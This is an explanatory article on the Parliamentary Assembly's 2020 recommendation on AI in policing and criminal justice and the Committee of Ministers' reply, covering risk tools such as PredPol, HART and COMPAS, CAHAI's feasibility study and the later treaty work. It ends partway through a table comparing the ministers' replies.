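# PACE Recommendation 2182 (2020) on AI in policing and criminal justice, and the Committee of Ministers' follow-up

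## The report behind the recommendation, 2018 to 2020

Recommendation 2182 (2020) is a short text on artificial intelligence (AI) in policing and criminal justice, which the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe adopted in October 2020. It is addressed to the governments of the Council's member states, which were then considering whether Europe needed a legal framework for AI. The Assembly asked them to take account of how seriously the use of AI by police and courts can affect human rights. The recommendation is based on a report by a Latvian member, Boriss Cilevičs, and the process took two years from the first motion to a committee vote.

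### The institutions and their texts

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg and founded in 1949. It is separate from the European Union, although 27 of its 47 member states also belonged to the Union in June 2020, according to a Council of Europe leaflet on its AI work. All 46 current members have joined the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights monitors how they apply it. The member states' foreign ministers form the Committee of Ministers, which takes the organisation's decisions and leaves routine work to the Ministers' Deputies. The Parliamentary Assembly, or PACE, consists of members of national parliaments. It cannot pass binding laws, but according to PACE's *The powers of the Assembly*, it has inspired around 40 per cent of the organisation's 200-odd conventions.

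The Assembly used both a resolution and a recommendation in this case. In a resolution, it states its own position, often with calls on member states, and the Committee of Ministers normally just takes note. In a recommendation, it sends the Committee of Ministers proposals that governments have the power to carry out. A recommendation needs a two-thirds majority, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology-assessment offices.

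The ministers answer a recommendation with a reply, a joint written response to the Assembly's proposals. PACE describes the governments as "obliged to respond", but the Ukrainian member Holovaty (2012) wrote in *Follow-up by the Committee of Ministers* that the ministers must consider a recommendation but need not reply to it. They have chosen to reply in detail since 1963, and since 1994 a two-thirds majority has been enough to adopt a reply. In 2003 their deputies undertook to answer within six months as far as possible. The ministers later told the Assembly in a reply that new guidelines provided for three months "whenever possible". Holovaty complained about the content of replies as much as their speed, saying that the ministers often took note of a proposal and then did nothing about it.

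### From the motion to the vote

Cilevičs is a former computer scientist who led human rights organisations in Latvia from the late 1980s and entered the Latvian parliament in 1998, according to the speakers' page of the Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2017*. He sat in the Assembly from 1999 to January 2023. PACE's *Mr Boriss CILEVIČS (Latvia, SOC)* lists him as chair of the Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights from January 2020, so he chaired the committee when it voted on his own report.

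On 26 September 2018 he and 23 other members, from four political groups, tabled the motion that began the process, PACE's *Justice by algorithm* (2018). They acknowledged that predictive tools had often been effective and that the authorities using them tended to value them, but they raised four concerns. Private companies usually supply the systems and treat the algorithms as commercial secrets, which prevents public scrutiny. If the input data are racially biased, the output will be too, however neutral it looks. Decision makers may hesitate to depart from an algorithm's recommendation. A police department may also lose control of its own data to a supplier and then have to keep renewing the contract at any price.

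In January 2019 the committee appointed Cilevičs as rapporteur, the member who writes the report and drafts the texts. On 14 and 15 November it met in Berlin and heard two British academics, Michael Veale of University College London and Marion Oswald of the University of Northumbria. According to *Justice by algorithm* (Cilevičs, 2020), Veale argued that cuts in social care create problems that end up with the police, who are also short of resources. He said that AI promises savings, so police priorities drift towards whatever a supplier's product can do. He wanted public bodies to keep enough expertise to be able to say no. Both experts also worried that, while one system may do limited harm, several used at successive stages of a case may do far more than anyone foresaw.

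Because the Covid-19 pandemic prevented a visit to West Midlands Police in England, Cilevičs spoke by video with two of its officers and with Tom McNeil of the ethics committee that advises the force and its elected commissioner. The force was leading a group of nine in building the National Data Analytics Solution, a system that used data about some five million people to estimate, for example, who might commit or suffer gun or knife crime. The ethics committee could only advise, but Cilevičs reported that the force had always followed its advice. McNeil told him that the committee had rejected a number of proposals, including a predictive model that community groups had commented on. Cilevičs also noted a structural weakness, which was that a future commissioner could let the committee lapse. The officers pointed out that the United Kingdom had no specific legislation on police use of AI.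 These first-hand accounts are useful, but they come from people involved in the arrangement they were describing.

According to a footnote in the provisional text of Cilevičs's *Justice by algorithm*, the committee unanimously adopted both drafts on 9 September 2020. The draft resolution made thirteen calls on member states, and the draft recommendation was addressed to the Committee of Ministers.

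### Three systems, as they looked in 2020

Cilevičs built his case mainly on PredPol, HART and COMPAS. He called all three "black boxes", meaning proprietary systems whose workings outsiders cannot inspect. The label fits HART rather loosely, because Durham police developed it with Cambridge researchers and said they would show the algorithm to a regulator. Cilevičs took this as a good argument for creating such a regulator.

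**PredPol** was a Californian company whose software forecast where and when particular crimes would occur. The software learned from two to five years of a police force's records, used only the type, place and time of each offence, and updated its forecasts daily. Kent Police, in south-east England, paid £100,000 a year for it from December 2012 to March 2018. An early four-month trial reportedly brought a 6 per cent fall in street crime. After five years, the force concluded that PredPol had a good record of predicting where crime was likely, but that it was harder to show that this information had reduced crime. Kent still planned to build its own system.

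Later evidence from the United States also casts doubt on the forecasts. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 of PredPol's 2018 forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched, or under half a per cent, even though a crime at any time in a shift of more than eleven hours counted as a match. Plainfield is one town of about 54,000 people, and victims do not report every crime, so the figure is weak evidence about Kent. PredPol had renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, and when the article appeared it was preparing to close at the end of 2023. Another American supplier, SoundThinking, had hired its engineers and was taking over its customers.

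HART, the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, assessed people instead of places. Durham police, in north-east England, trained it on data from 104,000 people arrested over five years. It rated each suspect's risk of committing a new serious offence within two years as low, medium or high, based mostly on offending history but also on age, gender and area. People rated medium risk could join Checkpoint, a four-month programme that replaced prosecution.

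Durham deliberately chose a version of HART that favoured "cautious errors", accepting more people wrongly rated high-risk in exchange for missing fewer dangerous people. This is a value judgement built into the software, and individuals bear the consequences. The chief constable had offered reassurance that HART was used to reduce reoffending and played no part in sentencing. Cilevičs answered that a person wrongly rated high-risk would lose access to Checkpoint and might end up in pre-trial detention. He also recorded that Durham added commercial marketing profiles from Experian in 2017, with categories such as "Asian heritage", and dropped them in 2018, reportedly for financial reasons.

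Cilevičs had less evidence for the motion's third worry, that officers might defer to the machine. One academic could imagine hurried officers relying on HART more than on their own judgement, and a detailed review of the tool had not ruled this out. Cilevičs cited no count of how often officers followed or overrode it. None of his three cases shows a police force losing control of its data, which was the motion's fourth worry.

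Durham stopped using HART in September 2020, the month of the committee's vote. Thompson (2022), in *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*, reported the force's explanation that the constant updating needed to satisfy ethical and legal oversight took too many resources. In preliminary results from a two-year comparison, which Thompson also reported, HART was right 53.8 per cent of the time and custody officers 52.2 per cent, with a wider gap for low-risk forecasts (78.8 against 66.5 per cent). Fair Trials, in *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police*, likened the overall figure to flipping a coin. This understates the tool's accuracy, since random guesses among three categories would be right only a third of the time. But a gain of 1.6 percentage points over the officers is small for a system that made 22,265 assessments of 12,200 people,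 according to figures Fair Trials obtained. The group dates HART's use from 2016 to 2021, a slightly later end than Durham gave.

**COMPAS** is an American product that estimates a defendant's or prisoner's risk of reoffending. Florida used it in bail decisions, New York in sentencing, and Wisconsin from sentencing through to parole. Here Cilevičs relied on *Machine Bias*, an investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) published by the news organisation ProPublica. It found that COMPAS made mistakes about equally often for black and white people, but the kinds of mistake differed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the figures for 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had labelled 44.9 per cent of black defendants high-risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did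 reoffend, it had labelled 47.7 per cent of white defendants low-risk, against 28.0 per cent of black defendants.

Cilevičs acknowledged that critics had disputed both the statistics and the reporting, but he did not go into their reasoning. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that among people labelled high-risk, similar proportions of each group reoffended. Both sides were right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 50 of the 100 people in one group reoffend, and 40 of the 100 in another. The tool flags 60 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and 60 per cent of the people it flags in each group reoffend, so it is fair by Northpointe's measure. In the first group it flags 50 people, including 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend, a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent. In the second it flags 40 people, including 16 of the 60 who do not reoffend, a rate of about 27 per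 cent. As long as the groups' reoffending rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, a tool cannot equalise all of these measures at once, so someone has to choose among them.

One of the critics had conceded that the apparent bias lay in the system, not in the tool. Cilevičs replied that the damage to individuals is much the same either way. That is fair as a point about harm, but the remedies differ. If the bias comes from arrests and convictions, a court that discards the software still has the biased records. The Pretrial Justice Institute, an American non-profit that had promoted such tools as an alternative to cash bail, withdrew its support in July 2020. It had seen detention rates fall while the detainees remained about 50 per cent black and 30 per cent white.

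COMPAS has outlived the other two. Its vendor dates the original to 1996 in equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* and presents a revised version, the COMPAS-R Core.

### How the feedback loop works

Cilevičs objected to both PredPol and HART because police data partly measure where the police have been. In an invented example, two districts, North and South, each have 100 offences a year. The police have ten patrols and, out of habit, send six to North and four to South. Each patrol detects five offences a year, and no offence enters the records in any other way. Using only these records, the software ranks the district with more recorded crime as riskier each year, and the force responds by moving one patrol there.

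| Year | Patrols (North / South) | Offences committed | Offences recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 / 4 | 100 / 100 | 30 / 20 |
| 2 | 7 / 3 | 100 / 100 | 35 / 15 |
| 3 | 8 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 40 / 10 |

By the third year North appears to have four times as much crime as South, though only the patrols have changed. The forecast seems to come true because officers find offences where they look. If most of North's residents belong to an ethnic minority, and the police originally concentrated on it for that reason, the software has turned old discrimination into an apparently objective score. Cilevičs called this "tech-washing".

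The strength of the loop depends on two assumptions in the example. If the force divided its patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the old six-to-four imbalance would persist but not grow. If victims reported every offence, the force would record 100 in each district wherever it sent patrols. The loop should therefore be strongest for offences that police discover on the street, such as drug possession, and weaker for burglary.

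Cilevičs described how the loop could work but did not measure it. HART's own analysts, including the project's lead police officer, had accepted that postcodes could start such a loop. A 2021 investigation by The Markup and Gizmodo found that PredPol's forecasts fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods in 38 American cities. The loop would produce that pattern, but so could other causes. A 2012 report by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, for instance, found that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes to the police.

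### The case for binding rules, and the committee that might write them

In paragraph 54 of his explanatory memorandum, Cilevičs explained why AI poses particular risks in criminal justice. The authorities there make decisions about surveillance, search, arrest, detention, sentencing and parole. Historical police data are often biased, and an algorithm can blur human responsibility and make a decision opaque and hard to challenge. He added that the articles on liberty and fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights already set strict requirements for this field, and he read them as confirming the need for legal regulation.

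In paragraph 55, Cilevičs wrote that existing human rights law applies to AI, but that its standards would best be defined further in a "specialised, binding instrument". He more likely meant a treaty on AI in general than one on policing, because the same paragraph also uses "specialised" for Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, which covers far more than the police. The phrase is in his memorandum but in neither of the drafts on which the committee voted.

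A body that could prepare such a treaty already existed. At a session in Helsinki on 17 May 2019, the ministers had told their deputies to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain, according to a Council of Europe (2019) committee paper. On 11 September the deputies set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI) to do that work. Its terms of reference, in the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), ran until 31 December 2021. They covered the "development, design and application" of AI in general, on the basis of the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and did not mention police or courts. Each member state had one vote, and the Assembly could send representatives without the right to vote.

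The 2018 motion predated CAHAI by a year, so CAHAI became an audience for the report only after work on it had begun. CAHAI first met on 18 November 2019, three days after the Berlin hearing ended, and decided to map AI's risks and opportunities as part of a feasibility study, which it later expected to adopt in December 2020. Cilevičs hoped that the Assembly's reports on separate fields, including his own, would guide that mapping. Addressing CAHAI also had a practical advantage, because work on an AI framework was already in the ministers' programme. Holovaty had observed in 2012 that the ministers no longer seemed inclined to start intergovernmental work outside their existing programme at the Assembly's request.

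## What Recommendation 2182 asked for, October 2020

During the pandemic, the Assembly replaced its usual October session with an enlarged meeting of its Standing Committee by videoconference. All Assembly members could speak, but only the committee's 60 or so members could vote, according to the Parliamentary Assembly's *‘Enlarged’ Standing Committee* (2020). On 22 October they adopted the recommendation by 29 votes to none and the accompanying resolution by 28 to none, with no abstentions, so only about half of those entitled to vote took part. The Assembly's *Minutes of the meeting held by videoconference* (2020) also record that speakers from Armenia and Azerbaijan used much of the debate to argue about the war between their countries, until other members protested.

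### Three paragraphs and one request

Recommendation 2182, which Cilevičs drafted, has three paragraphs. In the first, the Assembly refers to its resolution on the same subject and notes that CAHAI was already at work. In the second, it argues against leaving AI to differing national rules. The only request is in the third, where the Assembly asks the ministers to "take into account the particularly serious potential impact on human rights" of AI in policing and criminal justice when they assess whether a European legal framework for AI is necessary and feasible.

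The Assembly asked the ministers to give weight to the dangers of AI in policing when deciding whether Europe needed a new framework, but left them free to conclude that it did not. The Assembly did not ask here for a treaty, a ban on any system or a separate instrument on policing. This was less than Cilevičs had wanted, since paragraph 55 of his memorandum favoured a binding instrument.

In the debate he still supported the aim of a Council of Europe instrument on AI. He said that a system that recommends hotels does not raise the same concerns as one that recommends whether to grant bail, so some uses would need stricter rules than others. A report on one field could add findings on particular uses, which would help CAHAI decide whether an instrument was necessary and feasible. Such findings bear mainly on necessity, because evidence of serious harm is a reason to want rules but does little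 to show whether 47 governments could agree on them.

### The ethics shopping argument

The argument in the second paragraph has four steps, the last of which the Assembly left implicit:

1. All member states have the same basic human rights duties, notably under the European Convention on Human Rights.
2. Their rules on AI may nonetheless differ from country to country.
3. Such differences may lead to "ethics shopping", in which the development and use of AI move to places with lower ethical standards.
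4. The states therefore need common standards.

The third step comes almost word for word from the *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) by the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. Writing about AI and robotics in general, the group had observed that some countries were already legislating, for instance on self-driving cars, while others had yet to deal with the matter. Cilevičs credited the group when he quoted the passage in his memorandum, but the recommendation does not. The term "ethics-shopping" was also in use elsewhere by then, and appears in the title of Wagner's 2018 chapter, *Ethics as an escape from regulation*.

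This argument is weak for rules on how police use AI. A police force cannot relocate, and although developers and suppliers can, they may not need to. PredPol sold its forecasts to Kent from California, and a British law on what police may use would have bound Kent wherever the software came from. The argument is stronger for rules on development, such as limits on trying out unfinished products on the public. Without common standards, a company that faced strict limits at home could run its first trials with a police force in a laxer country, and the people there would bear the risk.

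Neither the European Group on Ethics nor Cilevičs offered evidence that this was happening, though the idea is plausible. They named no company that had moved and no country that had attracted one, and both wrote only that a patchwork "may" have this effect. In the debate, Cilevičs said that purely national rules might push research and development towards places with lower standards.

Cilevičs also reported objections to regulation. Some commentators oppose it because they think it would stifle innovation or cause AI companies to go "ethics shopping", moving to wherever the rules are laxer. Cilevičs also assumed that companies move towards laxer rules, but these commentators conclude that governments should regulate less. Others call regulation premature because the technology is still developing. Cilevičs replied that governments had long failed to challenge internet companies. Quoting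 Paul Nemitz, a law professor, he linked that failure to mass surveillance and the Cambridge Analytica scandal. He added that powerful corporations had controlled AI from the outset, so governments already knew enough about the technology and its owners to act.

That is a fair reply to the charge of acting too early, but it does not address relocation. His answer to relocation was harmonisation "on the widest possible scale", but a Council of Europe framework would have a limited reach. Common rules would remove the incentive to move between member states, but not the incentive to leave for a country outside the organisation, which a strict common standard could strengthen. The Assembly partly addressed this in two other recommendations of the same day, *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) and *Artificial intelligence and labour markets* (2020), where it suggested a convention that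 non-member states could join.

Even if the argument holds, it supports only common rules for AI in general. The Assembly gave its reason for treating policing as a special case in the resolution, where it pointed to the state's powers of surveillance, arrest, search, detention and force.

### Resolution 2342: five principles and thirteen calls

In Resolution 2342, also drafted by Cilevičs, the Assembly based regulation on five principles:

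- transparency
- justice and fairness, including non-discrimination
- human responsibility for decisions, including liability and remedies
- safety and security
- privacy and data protection

The same five principles appear in the Assembly's other AI reports of that month, according to its leaflet *Artificial Intelligence*. Cilevičs said in the debate that they were not controversial in themselves. The thirteen calls on member states are more specific, and the Standing Committee adopted them without changing the substance of the draft.

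Two of them concern the law. States should adopt a national legal framework for AI in policing and criminal justice, and every application, along with the data processing behind it, should have a sufficient legal basis. A Dutch case in Cilevičs's memorandum shows why the legal basis for data processing matters. Police in the Netherlands had built a system to find old unsolved cases that new forensic techniques might solve. The law did not let them keep some of the data long enough for this work, so the police chief decided to keep the data anyway and restrict access to a few "gatekeepers". The government accepted what it called a "deficiency in compliance with the law", because deleting the data would have hampered investigations. Cilevičs presented the system as one of the less threatening uses of AI, but he doubted that keeping the data this way was consistent with data protection principles.

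Most of the calls concern what an authority should do before using a system. It should justify the application, specify its purpose and confirm that it works in the setting where officers will use it. Kent Police would have struggled to confirm this, since after five years it still found it hard to show that PredPol had reduced crime. Authorities should also consult the public, including community representatives, and have staff who can evaluate what a supplier offers. Policy goals should not be limited to what AI can do, a concern Veale raised at the Berlin hearing. Human rights impact assessments should take place at the start and periodically afterwards, paying particular attention to minorities and vulnerable groups.

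States should also think carefully before adding AI to existing technology. Veale and Oswald had given the example of adding facial recognition to closed-circuit cameras, which produced a form of mass surveillance far beyond what people expected when the cameras were installed. They thought automated lip-reading could be added next.

The call for a register of all AI applications in the public sector also came from the two experts. The register is meant to let officials check a proposed system against those already in use and spot cumulative effects. The Assembly did not say that the public should be able to read it, whereas the draft resolution in *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (Lacroix, 2020), a parallel report by a Belgian member, called for a "public register". Defendants could not use a closed register to find out which systems had assessed them.

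Two further calls concern black-box systems. The essential decision-making processes should be explainable to both a system's users and the people it affects, and authorities should use only applications that they can scrutinise and test from within the place of operation. The experts had concluded that authorities should therefore exclude proprietary systems that do not allow such testing. The testing requirement would probably burden suppliers most, because they would have to give authorities access to their systems in order to sell them.

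The remaining calls are for effective, independent ethical oversight and effective judicial review. In Britain, Oswald and others had developed ALGO-CARE, a checklist of questions on matters such as accuracy, lawfulness and the possibility of challenge. The National Police Chiefs' Council had accepted it as a model of good practice for self-regulation. The Assembly wanted more than self-regulation, but did not say whether an oversight body's decisions should bind the police. An advisory committee like the one in the West Midlands might therefore satisfy the call for oversight if it were independent and effective enough.

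The resolution is much more demanding than the recommendation, but neither contains a ban. The Assembly listed facial recognition and predictive policing among the applications in use or under consideration, but did not ask for a moratorium on either. It also did not set a deadline or ask governments to report on their progress. It concluded that AI could bring significant benefits to policing and criminal justice if properly regulated.

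### Why the detail went to the states

The Assembly divided its requests between the two texts partly according to who could act on them. National parliaments and governments decide what powers the police have, what software they may buy and what a court may review. The Committee of Ministers controlled the work on a European framework.

But the Assembly did not have to divide its demands between a resolution and a recommendation. Its healthcare recommendation has no companion resolution, and in it the Assembly asked the ministers to encourage member states to take twelve national measures. Cilevičs put his thirteen calls in the resolution, and the recommendation only refers to them there. The ministers normally reply to recommendations but just take note of resolutions. The documents do not explain his choice. The Assembly's news item on his report covered the call for national legal frameworks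 but did not mention the recommendation.

### The other AI texts of the same day

The Assembly debated seven reports on AI. The official programme lists all seven, and the Assembly's leaflet lists the seven recommendations and six resolutions that resulted from them. Ángel Gurría, head of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), had spoken of eight reports when he addressed the committee on 12 October. Leblanc's article for the news agency Agence Europe, *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe calls for international convention*, gives five, leaving out those on discrimination and brain-computer interfaces.

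The other recommendations, besides those on policing, healthcare and labour markets, were *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), *Preventing discrimination caused by the use of artificial intelligence* (2020), *The brain-computer interface* (2020) and *Legal aspects of “autonomous” vehicles* (2020). The recommendations varied considerably in their requests about a legal framework for AI.

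| No. | Subject | Committee responsible | Request to the ministers on a legal framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2181 | Democratic governance | Political Affairs | Support preparation of a legally binding instrument, possibly a convention |
| 2182 | Policing and criminal justice | Legal Affairs | Take the impact on human rights into account |
| 2183 | Discrimination | Equality | Take the impact on equality rights into account |
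| 2184 | Brain-computer interfaces | Legal Affairs | Take the impact on human rights into account |
| 2185 | Healthcare | Social Affairs | Instruct CAHAI to prepare a dedicated instrument, preferably binding |
| 2186 | Labour markets | Social Affairs | Launch preparation of a comprehensive European instrument |
| 2187 | Automated driving | Legal Affairs | Take the impact on human rights into account |

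All three texts from the Legal Affairs Committee, including the one on cars, use nearly the same formula. The mild wording of Recommendation 2182 therefore looks like the committee's usual drafting, and it is not evidence that the Assembly thought policing less urgent than healthcare. Recommendation 2183 also uses the formula, but it refers to an "international" framework instead of a "European" one and does not make the ethics shopping argument.

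The Assembly made its case for a treaty mainly in Recommendation 2181, which it adopted by 26 votes to none. It said there that non-binding instruments and self-regulation had proved insufficient. It wanted an instrument that would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, apply to everyone involved and include ways of enforcing it. The rapporteur, Deborah Bergamini of Italy, said in the debate that the aim was to give political direction without constraining CAHAI.

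In the companion resolution, *Need for democratic governance of artificial intelligence* (2020), the Assembly called on the states taking part in CAHAI to work towards a binding instrument and to add sectoral ones "where necessary". This allowed for a separate European instrument on policing, but the Assembly did not ask for one there or in its two texts on policing.

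## The Committee of Ministers' reply, October 2021

The Committee of Ministers replied to Recommendation 2182 on 20 October 2021, two days short of a year after the Assembly adopted it. In 2003 the ministers' deputies had set themselves a target of six months for such replies. In the meantime CAHAI had finished its feasibility study and the foreign ministers had decided what kind of legal framework to explore, so much of the reply describes that decision.

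### CAHAI's feasibility study, December 2020

CAHAI adopted its feasibility study on 17 December 2020, eight weeks after the Assembly's vote. The Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020) reports that more than 200 people joined the three-day online meeting, which the Assembly's president, Rik Daems, helped to open.

The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), prepared by CAHAI, concluded that there was no legal vacuum because human rights and data protection treaties already applied to AI, but that these treaties left gaps. They state rights in broad terms, so judges might disagree about, for example, whether the right to a fair trial lets a defendant examine evidence that an AI system produced. The European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a case specifically about AI. Existing law also did not explicitly secure human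 oversight, technical robustness or explainability. Ethics guidelines covered some of these gaps, but organisations followed them voluntarily.

CAHAI compared several ways of filling the gaps. A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights would affirm new rights in the strongest form, but it would bind only the states that ratified it and would not suit detailed requirements. Amending Convention 108+ would use existing data protection authorities, but that treaty covers only personal data. A new convention could create specific rights and duties, though states might refuse to sign one that was too prescriptive. A framework convention would set out broad principles and leave states considerable freedom in applying them, but people could not normally rely on it in court until their own country had legislated. Non-binding texts are quick to adopt and revise, but CAHAI thought them not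 enough on their own because nobody can enforce them.

It recommended a binding "horizontal" instrument, either a convention or a framework convention, with general principles for all uses of AI, along with further instruments, binding or not, for particular sectors.

CAHAI observed that some tools for predicting reoffending rely on traits a suspect shares with others, such as address, income or nationality, which is hard to reconcile with sentencing people as individuals. If nobody can explain a tool's output, the defence cannot contest it on equal terms with the prosecution. CAHAI therefore suggested a right to examine and challenge AI-informed decisions in law enforcement and justice, and to have a human review them. When a court had used AI to reach a decision, the parties might need to see the training and testing data and learn how officials had interpreted the output. CAHAI accepted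 that national security and intellectual property could limit this access.

The Committee came close to the Assembly's resolution when it wrote that authorities should not buy systems from suppliers who refuse to lift trade secrecy where that secrecy prevents a human rights impact assessment. It also named remote biometric recognition that risks leading to mass surveillance as a possible case for a ban or moratorium, which the Assembly had not requested in either of its policing texts.

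The overlap is weak evidence that Cilevičs influenced the study. CAHAI listed his report twice, each time among the seven that the Assembly had adopted that October. It called only the report on democratic governance "of significant relevance", and it quoted Recommendation 2181 when discussing a possible convention. Its passages on police and courts cited other sources, including a 2018 study of COMPAS by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid.

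### The Hamburg decisions, May 2021

The foreign ministers took note of the study on 21 May 2021. Their session was nominally in Hamburg but took place by videoconference, according to the Council of Europe news item *Foreign Affairs Ministers encouraged the finalisation of the Second Additional Protocol*.

The ministers decided to prioritise work on "an appropriate legal framework" for AI, which should also be "conducive to innovation". They asked their deputies to focus on a framework combining a binding transversal instrument, which would set general principles for every use of AI, with binding or non-binding instruments for specific sectors. This was almost identical to CAHAI's proposal, which used "horizontal" instead of "transversal".

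The ministers worded the decision cautiously. They described the framework as "possible", and the deputies still had to examine "the full range of possible options". The ministers were most definite about the timetable. They wanted negotiations on the transversal instrument to begin by their next session, in May 2022. Those negotiations led to the Framework Convention of 2024.

### Comments from the human rights committee, June 2021

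The ministers had sent Recommendation 2182 to CAHAI, the CDDH and the CDPC "for information and possible comments". The CDDH, the committee on human rights, adopted its comments at its meeting of 15 to 18 June 2021. This was almost four weeks after the Hamburg decisions, so the comments could affect the wording of the reply but not the choice of a framework. The secretariat had drafted the comments, and members had until 7 June to propose changes, according to a Council of Europe meeting report.

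The Council of Europe's *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2182(2020)* (2021) contains six short paragraphs of comments. The committee stressed the importance of Cilevičs's report and wrote that it "fully shares" the Assembly's concern about ethics shopping. But it restated that concern only in terms of relocating AI development, whereas the Assembly had written of development and use. The committee did not explain why it left out use, which is the weaker part of the argument, and it offered no evidence that developers were moving.

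The CDDH also considered a handbook on human rights and AI "highly appropriate", but proposed postponing the work until 2022–2025 to avoid duplicating what other Council of Europe bodies were doing. It made no proposal of its own about policing and did not comment on any of the thirteen calls.

In their reply, the ministers did not mention comments from CAHAI, the CDPC or the CDDH, but they reused one of the CDDH's sentences almost word for word. In that sentence, the CDDH had reaffirmed that all member states' police and criminal justice systems should operate under the same basic human rights standards.

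### The crime committee's work on AI

The CDPC had just completed a feasibility study on AI and criminal law, which the CDDH said it was following closely. The study (Council of Europe, 2020) dealt with who is criminally liable when an AI system causes harm, rather than with AI in policing. The CDPC might nonetheless seem the obvious body to prepare an instrument on AI in policing, since it oversees the Council of Europe's work on crime prevention and control.

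The main example was automated driving. If a car kills a pedestrian while driving itself, the person in the driver's seat may have followed every rule, and existing offences may not apply to the manufacturer. The CDPC's working group sent member states a questionnaire on this in May 2019 and received 36 replies. The group found that some countries left all responsibility with the driver, while others let drivers turn their attention away as long as they were ready to take over. It recommended an international instrument that would also cover access to the data a car records and the use of that data as evidence.

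The working group expressly left out the justice system's own use of AI, including predictive policing, risk assessment, profiling and facial identification. This excluded all three systems on which Cilevičs had based his case. The group said other bodies were already studying the subject, but the only such assignment it cited concerned AI in prisons and probation services. It did not identify any body studying police use of AI.

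The CDPC adopted the study in September 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *AI and Criminal Law* (2020). After its November meeting, a drafting committee was to write an instrument focused on vehicles and automated driving. The Council of Europe's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Law* lists meetings of that committee in November 2021 and June 2022. The ministers later gave the CDPC the new task of preparing a legal instrument on criminal liability for the use of AI, expected by the end of 2025 according to a Council of Europe discussion paper.

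That date passed without an instrument. By February 2026 the project had narrowed to deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or altered images, sound or video that pass for real. *Discussion Paper on Deepfakes and Criminal Law* (Peralta Gutiérrez, 2026) reports the answers of 16 national delegations to a questionnaire. Twelve wanted an instrument of some kind, while Germany and the United Kingdom did not. Eleven thought a non-binding recommendation suitable, four a protocol to an existing treaty, and three a convention. At least one delegation was open to all three. In 2019 the CDPC had asked its working group to plan for "preferably a convention".

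Ten delegations also wanted the text to cover deepfakes used to fabricate evidence in criminal proceedings, which would matter to defendants. But the recommendation Peralta Gutiérrez outlined would mainly concern criminals who use AI, and would not regulate the tools police use to assess suspects.

### The reply, paragraph by paragraph

The reply, Doc. 15395, has four paragraphs. The first records that the ministers examined the recommendation and sent it to the three committees.

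In its reply, the Committee of Ministers accepted the Assembly's assessment of the risk. Citing Resolution 2342, the ministers agreed that AI may bring significant benefits to policing and criminal justice if governments regulate it properly, but that otherwise it could have "a particularly serious impact on human rights". They named non-discrimination, privacy and fair trial as specific concerns. The list is not exhaustive, but it omits the right to liberty, which matters when an algorithm influences a decision on bail or detention. Cilevičs had relied on that right, and CAHAI had discussed it together with fair trial.

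In the third paragraph the ministers pointed to standards that the Council of Europe already had, two of them by name. Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1, which they had adopted in April 2020, contains guidelines on the human rights impact of algorithmic systems. These are directed at governments as well as private companies, according to ECNL (2020), a civil society organisation, and states should review their laws and practices against them. The European Ethical Charter on the use of AI in judicial systems dates from December 2018 and comes from the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), which is a Council of Europe body despite its name. Under its five principles, AI tools should respect fundamental rights, avoid discriminating, be secure and of good quality, work openly and fairly without favouring anyone, and stay under their users' control.

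Both texts are relevant. The charter considers risk assessment in criminal cases, and CM/Rec(2020)1 is broad enough to cover software that police buy. But neither is binding, and both predate the Assembly's vote, so they do not address anything new in its request. CAHAI had also advised the ministers that texts of this kind could not replace binding rules.

The fourth paragraph summarises the Hamburg decisions, including the May 2022 date for negotiations. The ministers introduced the summary by saying they had acted "precisely to avoid 'regulatory patchworks'". This repeats the argument in the Assembly's second paragraph but omits the term "ethics shopping". The reply shows that the ministers found this argument acceptable in October 2021, but not that it motivated the Hamburg decisions in May, because they gave no such reason in the part of those decisions they quoted to the Assembly in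 July.

The ministers replied that work towards a binding instrument had priority, which went further on binding law than the Assembly had requested in Recommendation 2182. But they did not say that policing had influenced that decision or would shape the negotiations. They mentioned instruments for "specific sectors" without naming any, and the CDPC, the committee best placed to draft an instrument on policing, had excluded policing from its own project.

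The ministers also did not respond to the thirteen calls in the resolution, which were not addressed to them. But in their reply they cited the resolution's view of the risks and recalled that they had encouraged states to implement CM/Rec(2020)1. They could have similarly encouraged national laws on police AI, or a register of systems in use.

### Standard wording and particular wording

The Committee of Ministers had already replied to two other AI recommendations from October 2020, one on democratic governance and one on discrimination. Comparing the three replies shows which parts of the policing reply the Committee wrote specifically for it.

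| | 2181: democratic governance | 2182: policing | 2183: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of reply | 7 July 2021 | 20 October 2021 | 22 September 2021 |
| Committees consulted | None named | CDPC, CAHAI, CDDH | Anti-discrimination committee, CAHAI, CDDH |
| Hamburg decisions | Quoted at length | Summarised | Summarised, in nearly the same words |
| CAHAI's study | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Mentioned, noting its many references to equality |
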